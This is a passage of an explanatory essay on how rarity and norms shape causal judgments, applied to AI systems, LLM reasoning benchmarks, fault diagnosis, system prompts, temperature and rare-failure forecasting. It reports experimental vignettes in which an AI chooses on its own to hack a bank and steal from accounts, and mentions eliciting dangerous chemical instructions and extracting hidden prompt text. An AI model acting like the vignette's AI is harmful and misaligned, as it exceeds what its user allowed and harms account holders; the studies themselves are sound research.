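The answers about relevance followed much the same pattern as those about causes, including the differences between Benni's excuses. Across individuals, the two answers correlated at 0.65 when the questions were about the men, but only at 0.26 for their actions and 0.28 for the chemicals. The theory does not explain why the correlation is so much higher for people. One possible reason is that someone deciding whether to blame Benni would also naturally ask, "what could Benni have done differently?"

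Phillips and Kominsky then tried to directly change the alternatives people considered. In a variant of the pen story, a vending machine in an academic department dispenses pencils. Professor Smith pulls a red lever and an assistant pulls a black one. Both people are allowed to take pencils and both levers work properly, but a student later needs a pencil for a test and cannot get one. One group of participants described how the professor might not have taken a pencil, another described how the red lever might not have produced one, and a third only described the story. The 423 participants who passed the checks then rated two statements from 0 to 100.

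| What participants wrote about | "The professor caused the problem" | "The red lever caused the problem" |
|---|---|---|
| The professor acting differently | 32.99 | 10.05 |
| The lever working differently | 24.43 | 20.11 |
| The story as told | 18.22 | 8.62 |

Each exercise mainly raised the rating of the factor that participants had imagined differently. Nobody in the story broke a rule, so blame is unlikely to explain this. However, every average was well below the midpoint of 50, so participants still mostly denied that either the professor or the lever had caused the problem.

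The effect of Güver and Kneer's irrelevant rules is harder to explain. If Mark had worn a shirt to the festival, his cigarette would still have lit the powder, so imagining him in a shirt should not make him seem more of a cause. A defender of the view could reply that once Mark has broken any rule, readers may imagine him behaving better in general, perhaps by not smoking in a crowd. This would fit the garden result if people imagine a whole person or a whole chemical being different, not just a single act. But this reply is a guess, because Güver and Kneer did not ask what alternatives their participants had in mind. They accept that this leaves their evidence against the view preliminary.

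### What the agent knew

*I know what you did last summer (and how often)* reports three experiments testing Kirfel and Lagnado's idea that rarity affects causal judgments through what people seem to know. In the first, participants rated a person who acted unusually as more of a cause and assumed that this person knew more about what the others usually did. In the second, both people were equally uncertain, and participants no longer distinguished between them. In the third, behaviour that was normal in kind but unusual on that occasion still influenced causal ratings, and judgments about knowledge showed the same pattern.

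Kirfel and Jonathan Phillips, cited by Güver and Kneer, found that people who break a rule unknowingly are rated as no more of a cause than people who follow it. Almost every theory can explain this result, because someone who had no way of knowing the rule is less blameworthy, less accountable and less responsible for breaking it. Kirfel and Phillips favour the counterfactual explanation, in which ignorance makes the act seem less abnormal and so gives readers less reason to imagine an alternative.

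The festival results limit how far knowledge can explain the effect of rules. Participants did not reliably think Mark knew more about the coming injuries when he had broken a rule, but they still rated him as more of a cause. Mark did know in each case that he was ignoring a rule, so knowledge of the rule may be needed for the effect without explaining why an irrelevant rule should produce it.

### Levers, wires and blame

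Artefacts can be used to test whether the effect depends on blame. Nobody morally blames a wire, which knows nothing and cannot answer for its conduct. If people still name the wire that is out of place as the cause, the effect of a norm cannot always come from moral blame, accountability or knowledge. Hitchcock and Knobe's machine vignette produced this result, but it did not separate malfunction from rarity.

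Phillips and Kominsky removed that problem with another version of the vending-machine story, in which the red lever often malfunctions and drops a broken pencil along with the eraser it is supposed to dispense. Professor Smith, who is new and does not know this, pulls the red lever to get an eraser. The assistant pulls the black lever and gets a pencil, and later there is none for the student. The researchers compared this with a version in which everything works and everyone follows the rules, and with one in which the professor knowingly breaks a rule against faculty taking pencils. Participants chose one or both of the people, or one or both of the levers, as causes.

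Of 403 participants, 258 passed the checks. When the professor broke the rule, these participants tended to name the professor over the assistant, but showed no similar preference for the professor's lever. When the red lever malfunctioned, participants tended to name it over the black lever, but showed no similar preference for the professor. Their answers about which alternatives were relevant followed the same pattern. Participants also rated how likely the malfunction was, and their ratings confirmed that they did not consider it rare.

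This is the clearest evidence that a norm of proper functioning can affect causal judgments independently of rarity and moral blame. The comparison is imperfect because the professor in the malfunction version wanted an eraser, not a pencil, which gave readers another reason to attribute the outcome to the lever rather than the professor. Kominsky and Phillips (2019), in *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools*, extended the work to four experiments and again found that malfunctions affect judgments about artefacts much as immoral acts affect judgments about people. They also found that the link between causal judgments and relevant alternatives depends on the causal structure, which their view predicts and theories of blame do not.

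*Crossed Wires* (Sytsma, 2021) questions the assumption that nobody blames a wire. Its six studies of the machine vignette, with 1,492 participants in total, examined attributions of responsibility and blame as well as causation. The misplaced wire had the same effect on all three, and participants tended to say that it was responsible and to blame. They seemed to use these words in a broadly normative sense that was not distinctively moral. The responsibility view can therefore cover wires, as long as "responsible" means something like "at fault" in the way a faulty part is at fault.

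But these results do not show that judgments of responsibility produce the causal judgments. When people blame the weather for a late train, they may mean only that the weather caused the delay. If participants blamed the wire in this sense, they first judged that it was a cause and then used the word "blame" to express that judgment. The finding helps answer an objection to the responsibility view more than it supports that view over the counterfactual view. It helps Alicke's theory of culpable control less, because that theory requires a wish to condemn someone, which few people can feel toward a wire.

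The more a machine resembles an agent, the less useful it is for testing whether the norm effect concerns causes or blame. *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) reports that people attributed more agency to machines involved in accidents when the story called them "autonomous robots" instead of "machines", and blamed them more as a result. A norm effect for a wire or lever is hard to attribute to moral blame, but the same effect for a chatbot could come from moral blame, a judgment of malfunction, or both.

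### Predictions for the pharmacy's chatbot

The theories make different predictions about three conditions that could contribute to a chatbot giving a wrong dose. In the first, the chatbot does not check the dosage table it is meant to consult. In the second, an engineer has edited the system prompt without the required review. In the third, the temperature has an unusual value that no rule forbids. The table's entries are predictions inferred from the theories, not experimental results, and are based on the assumption that the wrong dose required the condition in question and at least one other.

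| Theory | Chatbot skips its check | Engineer skips the review | Unusual but permitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpable control | Rating rises if people feel like blaming the chatbot | Engineer's rating rises, even if the review could not have caught the error | No rise unless people dislike whoever chose the setting |
| Accountability | Rises if people think a chatbot can answer for its conduct | Engineer's rating rises, but the prompt's own rating does not | Can rise through ordinary causal reasoning |
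| Responsibility view | Rises, because the chatbot is at fault in a broad sense | Engineer's rating rises if the missing review is connected to the error | No rise merely because the setting is unusual |
| Counterfactual relevance | Rises, because people imagine the chatbot checking | Rises for the engineer, because people imagine the review taking place | Rises, because people imagine the usual temperature |
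| Knowledge-based view | Rises if people think the chatbot knew the risk | Rises if the engineer knew the rule and could foresee harm | Depends on what the person who chose the setting knew |

The chatbot's own lapse would be the weakest test, since every theory can predict a higher rating for it given a suitable assumption about how people see chatbots. For instance, *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports two studies in which people blamed agents who broke norms more than agents who did not, and this effect did not differ between humans and machines. That result alone would fit most of the table's first column.

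A better experiment would keep the engineer's edit the same and vary which rule the engineer broke. In one version, the engineer would skip a review that would have caught the error. In another, the engineer would get the review but ignore a rule about the font for the office's internal notes. If breaking the font rule raised the engineer's causal rating, that would favour culpable control or accountability over the responsibility view. Asking separately about the engineer and the prompt's text would then test accountability, which predicts that the rule affects only the answer about the engineer. The counterfactual view could explain that difference too, because participants might imagine the engineer acting differently without imagining different words in the prompt. So the experiment would also need to ask them which alternatives they had imagined.

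## Experiments in which one of the parties is an AI

An AI system is harder to classify than a professor or a wire, because people may see it as an agent, a component or something in between. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge a person and an AI that had both contributed to the same crime. In their story, an ordinary user named Henry Brown asks an AI that millions of people use to "generate money quickly", without mentioning banks or crime. The AI chooses on its own to hack, and steals money from hundreds of accounts at a bank.

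Fifty British and American participants rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on how much each had caused the losses. The AI averaged 80.4 and Brown 42.2. Blame ratings were similar to the causal ratings, at 78.4 for the AI and 45 for Brown. Participants also thought that the AI was better able to foresee the outcome, and that the losses were less likely to have happened without the AI than without Brown.

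The AI broke the law and Brown did not, so theories in which norms affect causal judgments predict this result. But the AI also chose the method, acted on purpose and acted last. Of the explanations participants gave for their ratings in their own words, 18% mentioned a broken norm, 26% intention or foresight, and 20% autonomy.

### Who chose the crime and who carried it out

Two further studies, with about 160 participants each, changed the division of labour. In one version Brown explicitly orders the AI to break into the bank. In other versions the AI gives the instruction and Brown does the hacking.

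| Story | Who broke the law | Who chose hacking | Who did the hacking | Causal rating of Brown | Causal rating of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown asks for money | AI | AI | AI | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| Brown orders the hack | Both | Brown | AI | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| AI asks for money | Brown | Brown | Brown | 92.7 | 27.4 |
| AI orders the hack | Both | AI | Brown | 84.4 | 56.3 |

(For the swapped stories, the paper's text and tables disagree by up to about two points, which is too little to affect the comparison. The figures above come from its tables.)

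When the request was only for money, only one party broke the law, and that party also chose the method and carried it out, so we cannot tell from the ratings which of these mattered. When one party ordered the hack, both took part in a crime, and participants rated Brown higher whether he gave the order or obeyed it. Breaking a norm cannot explain that difference, because both parties had broken one.

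Carro and Lagnado think perceived autonomy explains it. A person can refuse an order, whereas an AI that follows one may seem more like a tool. In a further version, Brown only tells the AI about his political plans, and the AI forms the goal of getting money by itself. The AI has more autonomy here than in the story where Brown asks for money, but its rating hardly changed (78.1). If autonomy matters, choosing the method seems to have given the AI enough of it.

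The AI's rating was 17 points lower when Brown ordered the crime than when he only asked for money, although the AI committed the same crime in both cases. This looks like supersession, but sufficiency, the usual explanation, fits poorly because the hack would have been enough to empty the accounts whatever Brown had said. So the lower rating probably has more to do with the AI acting under orders.

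Participants were not simply applying the but-for test either. When Brown ordered the hack, their causal ratings of him and the AI differed by 20 points, even though they thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without him as without the AI.

The swapped stories also allow a comparison between a person and an AI in the same role. Brown's rating was 13 to 26 points higher than the AI's in all four roles, which suggests that people see a person as more of a cause than an AI that breaks the same rule. The gap was smallest when the party being rated had freely chosen to hack the bank. However, the swapped stories had a separately recruited group of participants, who were about seven years older on average. The stories also describe the user who orders the hack as "malicious" but the AI that orders it as "rogue".

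### A developer who ignored or skipped the tests

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In the story where Brown orders the hack, the developer's tests had shown that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the story where Brown asks for money, the developer had not done enough security testing to meet technical standards.

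| Story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack; developer ignored test results | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| Brown asks for money; developer tested too little | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |

In each story, the developer's causal rating did not differ reliably from that of the party that chose to hack the bank. The developer did not intend the theft and was far removed from it, so this is the best sign in the five studies that breaking a norm affects causal ratings apart from intention and closeness. But no version included a developer who had tested the system properly, so participants might have given any developer a high rating.

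The study also bears on the idea that norms affect causal judgments through what agents know. Participants rated the developer who had seen the test results as better able to foresee the harm than the one who had tested too little (80.8 against 61.7), but their causal ratings of the two did not reliably differ. Perhaps they thought that ignorance does not excuse a developer who tests too little.

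Brown's conduct changed too. In the second story he leaves the AI running while he shops for groceries, although the developer expects users to supervise it constantly. Carro and Lagnado say he violated no norm, but he plainly ignored an expectation. If that raised his rating, something else lowered it by more, because his rating was 38.1, compared with 50.9 in the story without a developer.

The paper concludes that adding a developer makes the user, but not the AI, seem less of a cause. The evidence for this is thin, because the AI's rating also fell, from 79.5 to 73.3, and the difference between its fall and the user's was not significant. When Brown ordered the hack, adding the developer did not lower his causal rating at all.

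The tables in the appendix are a better source for this study's results than the main text, where the results paragraph repeats the one for the fifth study. But the appendix gives the developer's average across both stories as 70.9, which is an error because it is lower than the average in either story.

### Dividing the AI into parts

In the fifth study, the AI consists of a language model, which interprets Brown's request and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carries them out. When Brown asked only for money, the tool's causal rating averaged 78.4, the language model's 68.7 and Brown's 25.0. Participants rated the tool higher than the language model even though the language model had directed it to hack the accounts. They did the reverse when Brown ordered the AI to hack the bank, rating the party that gave the order higher. Closeness to the harm may matter more when both parties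 are machines. When Brown ordered the hack in this study, his rating averaged 88.7, and the ratings of the two components did not reliably differ.

Brown's rating of 25.0 is about half what it was when the story described the AI as a single system, although his request was the same. If this result holds up, an incident report that lists an AI's components separately could make its user look like less of a cause without changing any fact about the user.

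The paper also reports that dividing the AI lowered the AI's own rating from 79.5 to 68.7. But 68.7 is the language model's rating alone. According to the method section, the second figure should be the average for the two components, about 73.5, so the fall was a little over half as large as reported.

### The same breach by a person and by a machine

Earlier research mostly compared how much blame people and machines received, and much of it concerned driving. Carro and Lagnado cite studies by Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) and Mei and colleagues (2025), which found that people blame automated vehicles more than human drivers. By contrast, in a 2021 study set in agriculture, Stuart and Kneer found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision.

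Meier and colleagues examined what happens when only the person or only the machine breaks a norm, which these comparisons do not show. They ran three studies with 628 participants, using stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. In each story, a person and a machine act independently and both contribute to harm. Participants put more blame on whichever one had broken the norm. In the third study, blaming one party more led participants to blame the other less, regardless of which was the machine.

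That trade-off could be supersession, or it could mean that people have a fixed amount of blame to share out. Comparing conjunctive with disjunctive stories, as in the motion-detector experiments, would distinguish these explanations.

Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold autonomous machines to the same moral standards as humans, whereas participants in the bank study rated the human higher in every role. The difference may arise because one party always instructs the other in the bank story, but neither directs the other in the driving, medical and military stories. This cannot be the whole explanation, because when each freely chose to hack the bank after a vague request, Brown still scored 92.7 and the AI 79.5. Blame and causal ratings can also differ, although in the bank study blame showed the same gap.

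### Rarity, which these studies leave out

None of these experiments varied how often the AI behaved as it did. Readers of the bank story are not told how often the AI commits crimes, but they presumably assume that a system with millions of users rarely robs banks, which makes the hack abnormal by both statistical and prescriptive norms. It is unclear whether anyone has varied how rare an AI's behavior is separately from whether it breaks a rule.

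The pharmacy's chatbot could supply such an experiment. Each participant would read one of four versions of a story in which the chatbot skips its check of the dosage table and gives a wrong dose:

| How often the chatbot skips the check | Its instructions require the check | Its instructions make the check optional |
|---|---|---|
| In 1 answer out of 200 | Rare and forbidden | Rare but permitted |
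| In 190 answers out of 200 | Common but forbidden | Common and permitted |

The wrong dose would occur only if an engineer had also edited the system prompt, and participants would rate the chatbot and the edit separately. The story would have to state that the chatbot skips the check equally often at every other pharmacy, since participants might otherwise choose different reference classes. It would also have to hold constant who chose what, who acted last and what anyone knew.

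If people judge the chatbot as κ predicts, they will rate it higher both when the omission is rare and when it is forbidden. If they judge it as they judged John, the habitual pen-taker, they will give the higher rating to the chatbot that usually skips the check. A second set of stories, in which either the omission or the edit is enough on its own, would test whether both effects reverse.

Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. The researchers could ask participants whether the chatbot had malfunctioned, which would show whether participants treated a rare omission as a fault, and so as violating a norm of proper functioning. They could also replace the chatbot with a human assistant in half of the stories, which would show whether people weigh rarity differently for an AI.

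### What language models call the cause

Engineers now use language models to find the causes of failures, so it matters whether the models favour abnormal conditions. In *MoCa*, an early test of this, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 144 stories from 20 papers on causal judgment. For each story, they asked 25 people and a range of models whether a particular person or event had caused the outcome.

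People were about 25 percentage points more likely to answer yes when the event was abnormal. This effect was even larger for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 but absent in the smaller models. The researchers suspect that the smaller models could not tell which event violated the norm. This seems plausible because, when asked to explain ten answers that differed from people's, one small model got the facts of the story wrong in eight cases and GPT-4 in none.

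The study also compared stories about prescriptive norms with stories about statistical ones. People, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 said yes more often in the prescriptive stories, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT said yes much more often in the statistical ones. Nie and colleagues take this to mean that the training method can change a model's tendencies.

That result does not show that ChatGPT would choose a rare event over a forbidden one in the same story. To compare the two kinds of norm, the researchers averaged the answers to all the stories of each kind, including those in which the event conformed to the norm. The two sets of stories also differed in other ways. All of these models are several generations old.

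More recent work reports how often models agree with people, but not how much the models favour abnormal events. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, tested models on 1,093 yes-or-no questions, most of which GPT-4o produced by moving published stories to new settings. Seven models from 2023 and 2024 matched the majority human answer on 59% to 65% of the questions. Four people who tried 100 of the questions averaged about 66%.

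The researchers then had the models follow a fixed procedure. The model listed the events and judged whether each was necessary, sufficient, intended or in breach of a norm, and a set of rules turned these judgments into an answer. When the outcome required several events, the rules counted an event as a cause if it broke a norm or was intended. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 64% to 72%. This gain may be partly due to building the human preference for abnormal events into the procedure, but the label for a broken norm covers both rarity and rule-breaking, so the result cannot separate their effects.

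The rules also depart from the human evidence when two simultaneous events were each enough for the outcome. They select the event that bears more responsibility, which the model determines from norms and intentions, and this would normally be the rule-breaker's action. In the experiments on abnormal deflation, however, people rated the rule-breaker as less of a cause in such cases.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models' judgments of responsibility and blame with human judgments on 7,639 questions. The models agreed with people only partly, and larger models agreed more. The researchers also looked inside some models for signs of five features that affect human judgments. These include obligation (whether someone had a duty to prevent the harm), which is close to a prescriptive norm, but not rarity.

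### Language models that diagnose faults

Rarity is central when a language model diagnoses a fault in a computer system, because monitoring software usually selects the evidence by how unusual it is. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, a small model, diagnosed faults in a bank's software. Each component came with scores for how far its readings were from their recent average. In 76% of 640 attempts, the model's stated reason for its choice of cause was a large score, but the faulty component had the largest score in only 8% of incidents.

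In 68% of attempts, the final answer also departed from the model's own analysis of how the fault had spread. A larger model that other researchers had trained for this task similarly named the component with the most abnormal readings 72% of the time. It was right in 83% of the incidents where that component was at fault, and in none of the others.

This differs somewhat from the preference that psychologists find in people. In the pen story, the professor's and the assistant's actions were both real conditions of the shortage, so naming either is accurate. Many of the unusual readings in the bank's software were symptoms of the fault or routine fluctuations, so a model that names them as causes is wrong. The model also received few other readings, because the monitoring software had already discarded those that looked normal.

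Part of the problem was that the software compared each reading with the few minutes before the incident. One server's memory use rises and falls every five minutes as the system clears out old data, and the software flagged it as abnormal in 97% of periods when nothing was wrong. When the researchers compared the readings with all the fault-free periods instead, the rate fell to 4%. They then told the model how often each signal looked abnormal in normal operation, and trained it on pairs of its own better and worse diagnoses. It got 48.7% of the bank's incidents entirely right, compared with 18.5% for an earlier system built on a larger model.

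Other models make related mistakes. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on simulated diagnoses of two software systems and identified 16 kinds of reasoning failure. One was blaming the component that showed a symptom instead of the one that caused it. Even with three guesses, the best model found the right component and type of fault in 36% of cases on one system and 9% on the other.

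Rerunning the failure reduces the need to judge a step by how it looks. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method for AI agents in which a language model proposes corrected versions of one step and the system reruns everything after it. A step counts as responsible if correcting it changes the outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead has the same agent take the step again, with its usual randomness, and measures how much the results change.

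Both methods compare a step the agent took with an alternative, but they choose the alternative by different norms. The first uses what the agent should have done according to a model, which is a prescriptive norm, and the second uses what the agent usually does, which is a statistical norm. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot skips its check in 190 of 200 answers. Correcting the omission would probably prevent the wrong dose, so the omission would count as responsible under the first method. Under the second, it would count as making little difference, because the chatbot would usually skip the check again if it repeated the step.

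## What counts as normal for a language model

An engineer who reports that a chatbot's settings were "normal" when it failed could mean that they were the default, that they were common among people who use the model, that the developer recommended them, or that the developer merely permitted them. Commonness is a statistical norm. Recommendations and permissions are both prescriptive norms, but they differ in force because a business can ignore a developer's recommendation without breaking a rule.

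People often treat a default as both statistically and prescriptively normal, assuming that most users leave it alone and that whoever chose it had a good reason. These assumptions often fail for language models, so an investigator has to check separately what is typical and what is prescribed for the system prompt, the temperature, the user's input and the model's replies.

### System prompts

The default system prompt depends on how someone reaches the model. In Anthropic's Claude app, the model already has long instructions from Anthropic. A business that sends requests to the same model from its own software starts with an empty system prompt and writes its own.

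Anthropic publishes the core prompt for its app, but the model receives more than that. The programmer Simon Willison learned from a conversation with Claude that more blocks of text follow the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on. They cover topics such as when Claude may end a conversation, how its memory works and how it should cite web pages. The published text also omits the descriptions of Claude's tools, which Willison got by asking the model to list them. Both findings rely on a model's account of its own input, which could contain mistakes.

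The default prompt also changes over time. Willison (2025) quotes a passage from the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 that allows the model to insist on kindness from a rude user. Anthropic added the same passage to the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on November 19, 2025, when both were already in use, so their default instructions changed without a new model. Other changes come with a new model, such as the new paragraph in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 against giving guidance on making illegal drugs. An investigator who wants to know whether a chatbot had its default prompt therefore needs the date and the list of active features as well as the model's name.

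A model with no system prompt still has habits from its training. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, describes several in GPT-6 Astra. The model often asks a question where earlier models would have made an assumption, and tends to arrange its answers in lists and tables. On small coding tasks, it may run more tests than the task needs. OpenAI supplies ready-made instructions for changing each of these habits, and for many applications it recommends departing from the model's default behaviour.

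One of these ready-made instructions, meant for developers who want Astra to work more independently, tells the model not to add unsolicited warnings or disclaimers about hypothetical risks. Suppose an engineer at the pharmacy copies it into the chatbot's prompt, and the chatbot then gives a customer a correct dose without mentioning that the medicine is dangerous with alcohol. The engineer can truthfully say that OpenAI recommended the wording, but OpenAI recommended it for finishing tasks with fewer interruptions and told developers to evaluate such prompts on their own work. An investigator therefore has to ask whether the deployer used the wording for the purpose OpenAI recommended it for.

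A custom prompt can be unusual among the prompts a model receives, even though businesses normally adapt models by writing one. The pharmacy's prompt mentions its own dosage table and products, so probably no other deployment uses the same words. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assume that this kind of customization is normal. To study how a model behaves in different roles, they generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine.

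This conflict is partly about the reference class, but it also depends on how finely someone describes the prompt. Almost every custom prompt is rare in its exact wording, so rare wording cannot make one abnormal. It is more useful to pick a feature that could have affected the outcome, such as an instruction to consult the dosage table, and count how many similar deployments share it. If nine in ten pharmacies include that instruction and this one left it out, the omission is rare in a way that is relevant to the overdose advice.

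The developer and the deployer will tend to describe the same prompt differently after a failure. The developer can point out that the model behaved well under the prompts used in testing, while the deployer can reply that it wrote its own instructions, as every customer does. Both may be right about the frequencies. The deployer can also appeal to proper functioning. The developer sells the model for use with custom instructions, so a model that gives dangerous answers under reasonable instructions is not working as it should.

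Advice from the developer can weaken that argument. OpenAI warns that Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files it reads while working, and strongly recommends that developers audit those files. A deployer who skips the audit has broken no rule, but the developer had warned about the resulting failure.

### Temperature

For each token that could come next, a language model computes a score, z. Software then turns the scores into probabilities. As Real Python, a programming tutorial site, explains, it first divides each score by the temperature, T:

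p_i ∝ exp(z_i/T)

Here p_i is the probability of token i, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each exp(z_i/T) by the sum of these terms over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1. The lower the temperature T, the more the differences between scores affect the probabilities.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has written "Take one tablet", and the next token can only be "daily", which is right, or "hourly", which is dangerous. If the score for "daily" is higher by 4, the probability of "hourly" at temperature T is 1/(1 + exp(4/T)). The last column of the table gives the chance that the chatbot picks the lower-scoring token at least once in a longer reply with 40 separate choices like this one.

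| Temperature | Probability of the weaker token | How often that happens | At least one weaker token in 40 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | About 1 in 3,000 | 1.3% |
| 1.0 | 0.018 | About 1 in 56 | 52% |
| 1.5 | 0.065 | About 1 in 15 | 93% |

At a temperature of 1, a common default, the chatbot would write "hourly" in about one of every 56 replies. The setting would be normal in every sense, but the draw would still be rare. More than half of long replies contain some unlikely token, so it would also be normal for a long reply to have one. Most such tokens are harmless, for instance because they are synonyms of the likelier word.

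Lowering the temperature helps only if the right token has the higher score. If "hourly" had scored higher by 4, the chatbot would write it 98.2% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99.97% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the software takes the token with the highest score. In Mistral AI's example, a model always answers "Dragon" at 0 but can also start a word such as "Unicorn" at 0.2. According to Real Python, a model's output is not fully repeatable even at 0, so a deployer who chose that setting cannot be sure that a rerun will reproduce a failure.

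The default temperature varies across the industry. Moonshot AI's *Model Parameter Reference* lists defaults of 0.0, 0.6 and 1.0 for three of the company's model families. Software that sits between the user and the model can also set its own default. Roo Code, a programming tool, uses 0.0 for most models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. A programmer who has never changed the setting may therefore be running a model at a temperature its developer did not choose.

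A model's default temperature can differ from what its developer recommends. In 2024 DeepSeek set the default temperature of its chat model to 1.0 but recommended 0.0 for coding and mathematics and 1.25 for creative writing. For its separate coding model, the company recommended keeping the default of 1.0. A programmer who kept the default would therefore have followed DeepSeek's advice with the coding model but not with the chat model.

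More recently, developers have advised against changing the temperature at all. Google Cloud strongly recommends keeping Gemini 3 at the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may make the model loop or perform worse. This reverses an older rule of thumb that a low temperature was the careful choice for factual work. A pharmacy that set Gemini 3 to 0.2 for accuracy would have departed from both the default and the advice, even though the value was permitted and the motive was good.

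Many current models no longer accept the setting:

- **Anthropic:** any value other than the default returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* warn that the setting can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which the company released in October 2026.
- **OpenAI:** developers must remove the temperature from a request unless they turn the model's reasoning off, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow that.
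- **Google:** Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the setting, and Google plans for later generations to return an error.
- **Moonshot AI:** developers cannot change the temperature of Kimi K2.6.

Developers can still change the setting in some models. According to Tencent Cloud, DeepSeek V4 accepts any value from 0 to 2, with a default of 1.

When a model's developer has fixed the temperature, the default is also the most common value and the only permitted one. The setting is then constant, like the weights, so nobody will pick it out as the cause of a failure, though the model may still choose its tokens at random. Google suggests that developers who want more consistent answers write explicit rules into the system instructions, so that consistency depends on those instructions instead of the temperature.

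The change can also mislead an investigator who reads only the deployer's code. Suppose the pharmacy ran an older model at 0.2 and then moved to Gemini 3.6 Flash without deleting that line. The code would still contain the unusual value, but the model would ignore it, so it would have made no difference to the failure. This could not happen unnoticed with Claude Opus 4.8, because the request would fail.

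Non-default values can also have side effects. Anthropic adds a hidden statistical mark to text from some of its models so that others can identify it as AI-generated. Text from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still accepts a temperature setting, might lack the mark if the developer has changed the temperature from its default.

### User inputs

Nobody sets a default question for a chatbot's users, so "normal" input usually means common input. Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, automatically classified a large sample of conversations. Nearly 80% were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. About 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play. Anthropic, in *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), found that 2.9% of Claude conversations were emotional, but it used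 a different definition and studied a different product, so the gap between the two figures is weak evidence of any difference between the users.

Most conversations are also short. *WildChat* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) collected a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing them. The conversations averaged about 2.5 exchanges each. People who accept such an offer may not be typical users, and the average doesn't show that a few conversations run to hundreds of messages.

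How rare sensitive conversations are depends on whether one counts people or messages. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so although such conversations were unusual for any one user, about 1.2 million people had them each week and the company was constantly dealing with them.

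In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, but after many messages give an answer that violated the safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI reported that a newer model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations, though even a failure rate of a few percent matters in conversations about suicide.

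A kind of input that is rare among all conversations can be common among failures. Suppose 1% of conversations are long, and safeguards fail in 1 in 1,000 long conversations but only 1 in 100,000 short ones. Ten million conversations would then include about 100 long failures and 99 short ones. An investigator who compared a long failed conversation with ordinary traffic would find its length unusual, but one who compared it with past failures would find that about half of them were also long.

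An investigator who judges by frequency might name the length of the conversation as the cause. But users are allowed to talk for as long as the product lets them, and developers advertise long conversations. Anthropic lists a limit of a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, enough for several novels, and has added a feature that makes long conversations faster. A developer who sells this capacity cannot easily treat a long conversation as misuse. Under the norm of proper functioning, the abnormal condition is the safeguard that stopped working.

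The same reasoning applies to the customer's odd phrasing in the pharmacy case. A public chatbot will receive misspellings, half-finished sentences and late-night questions from worried parents. It will see rare wordings every day, even though each one is rare, and the pharmacy chose a system that accepts free text.

### Rare per reply, routine per day

If a model gives a billion replies a day and one in 10 million contains a certain failure, the failure happens about 100 times a day. A pharmacy whose chatbot gives 1,000 replies a day would expect to see it about once every 27 years. The pharmacy can reasonably regard its one case as a freak event, but the model's developer cannot.

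Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a failure that occurs once in 10 million replies. A test of 1,000 replies would catch it in about one run out of 10,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10 million, a developer would need about 30 million replies in a row without a failure. Jones and colleagues note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of questions, while deployed models answer billions a day.

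Their solution is to measure each test question's "elicitation probability", the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A question that gets a refusal in the test might still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Researchers can estimate the probability by asking the same question many times or, if they are looking for particular words, by reading the model's token probabilities directly.

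Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities follow a regular pattern. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds. Then, for large n,

−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−c)

where C and c are positive numbers that the researchers fit to the ten highest results in the test. In other words, if Q(n) is written as 10^(−k), each tenfold increase in n multiplies k by the same factor. In an invented example the factor is 0.75, and a developer has tested 1,000 questions:

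| One question in | k | Its elicitation probability is at least | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | About 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | About 1 in 50 | Forecast |

The researchers tried the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the most dangerous question in a set of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, but a developer deciding whether to release a model may need only the order of magnitude. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safe. Across all the sizes the researchers tried, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed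 a bell-shaped distribution.

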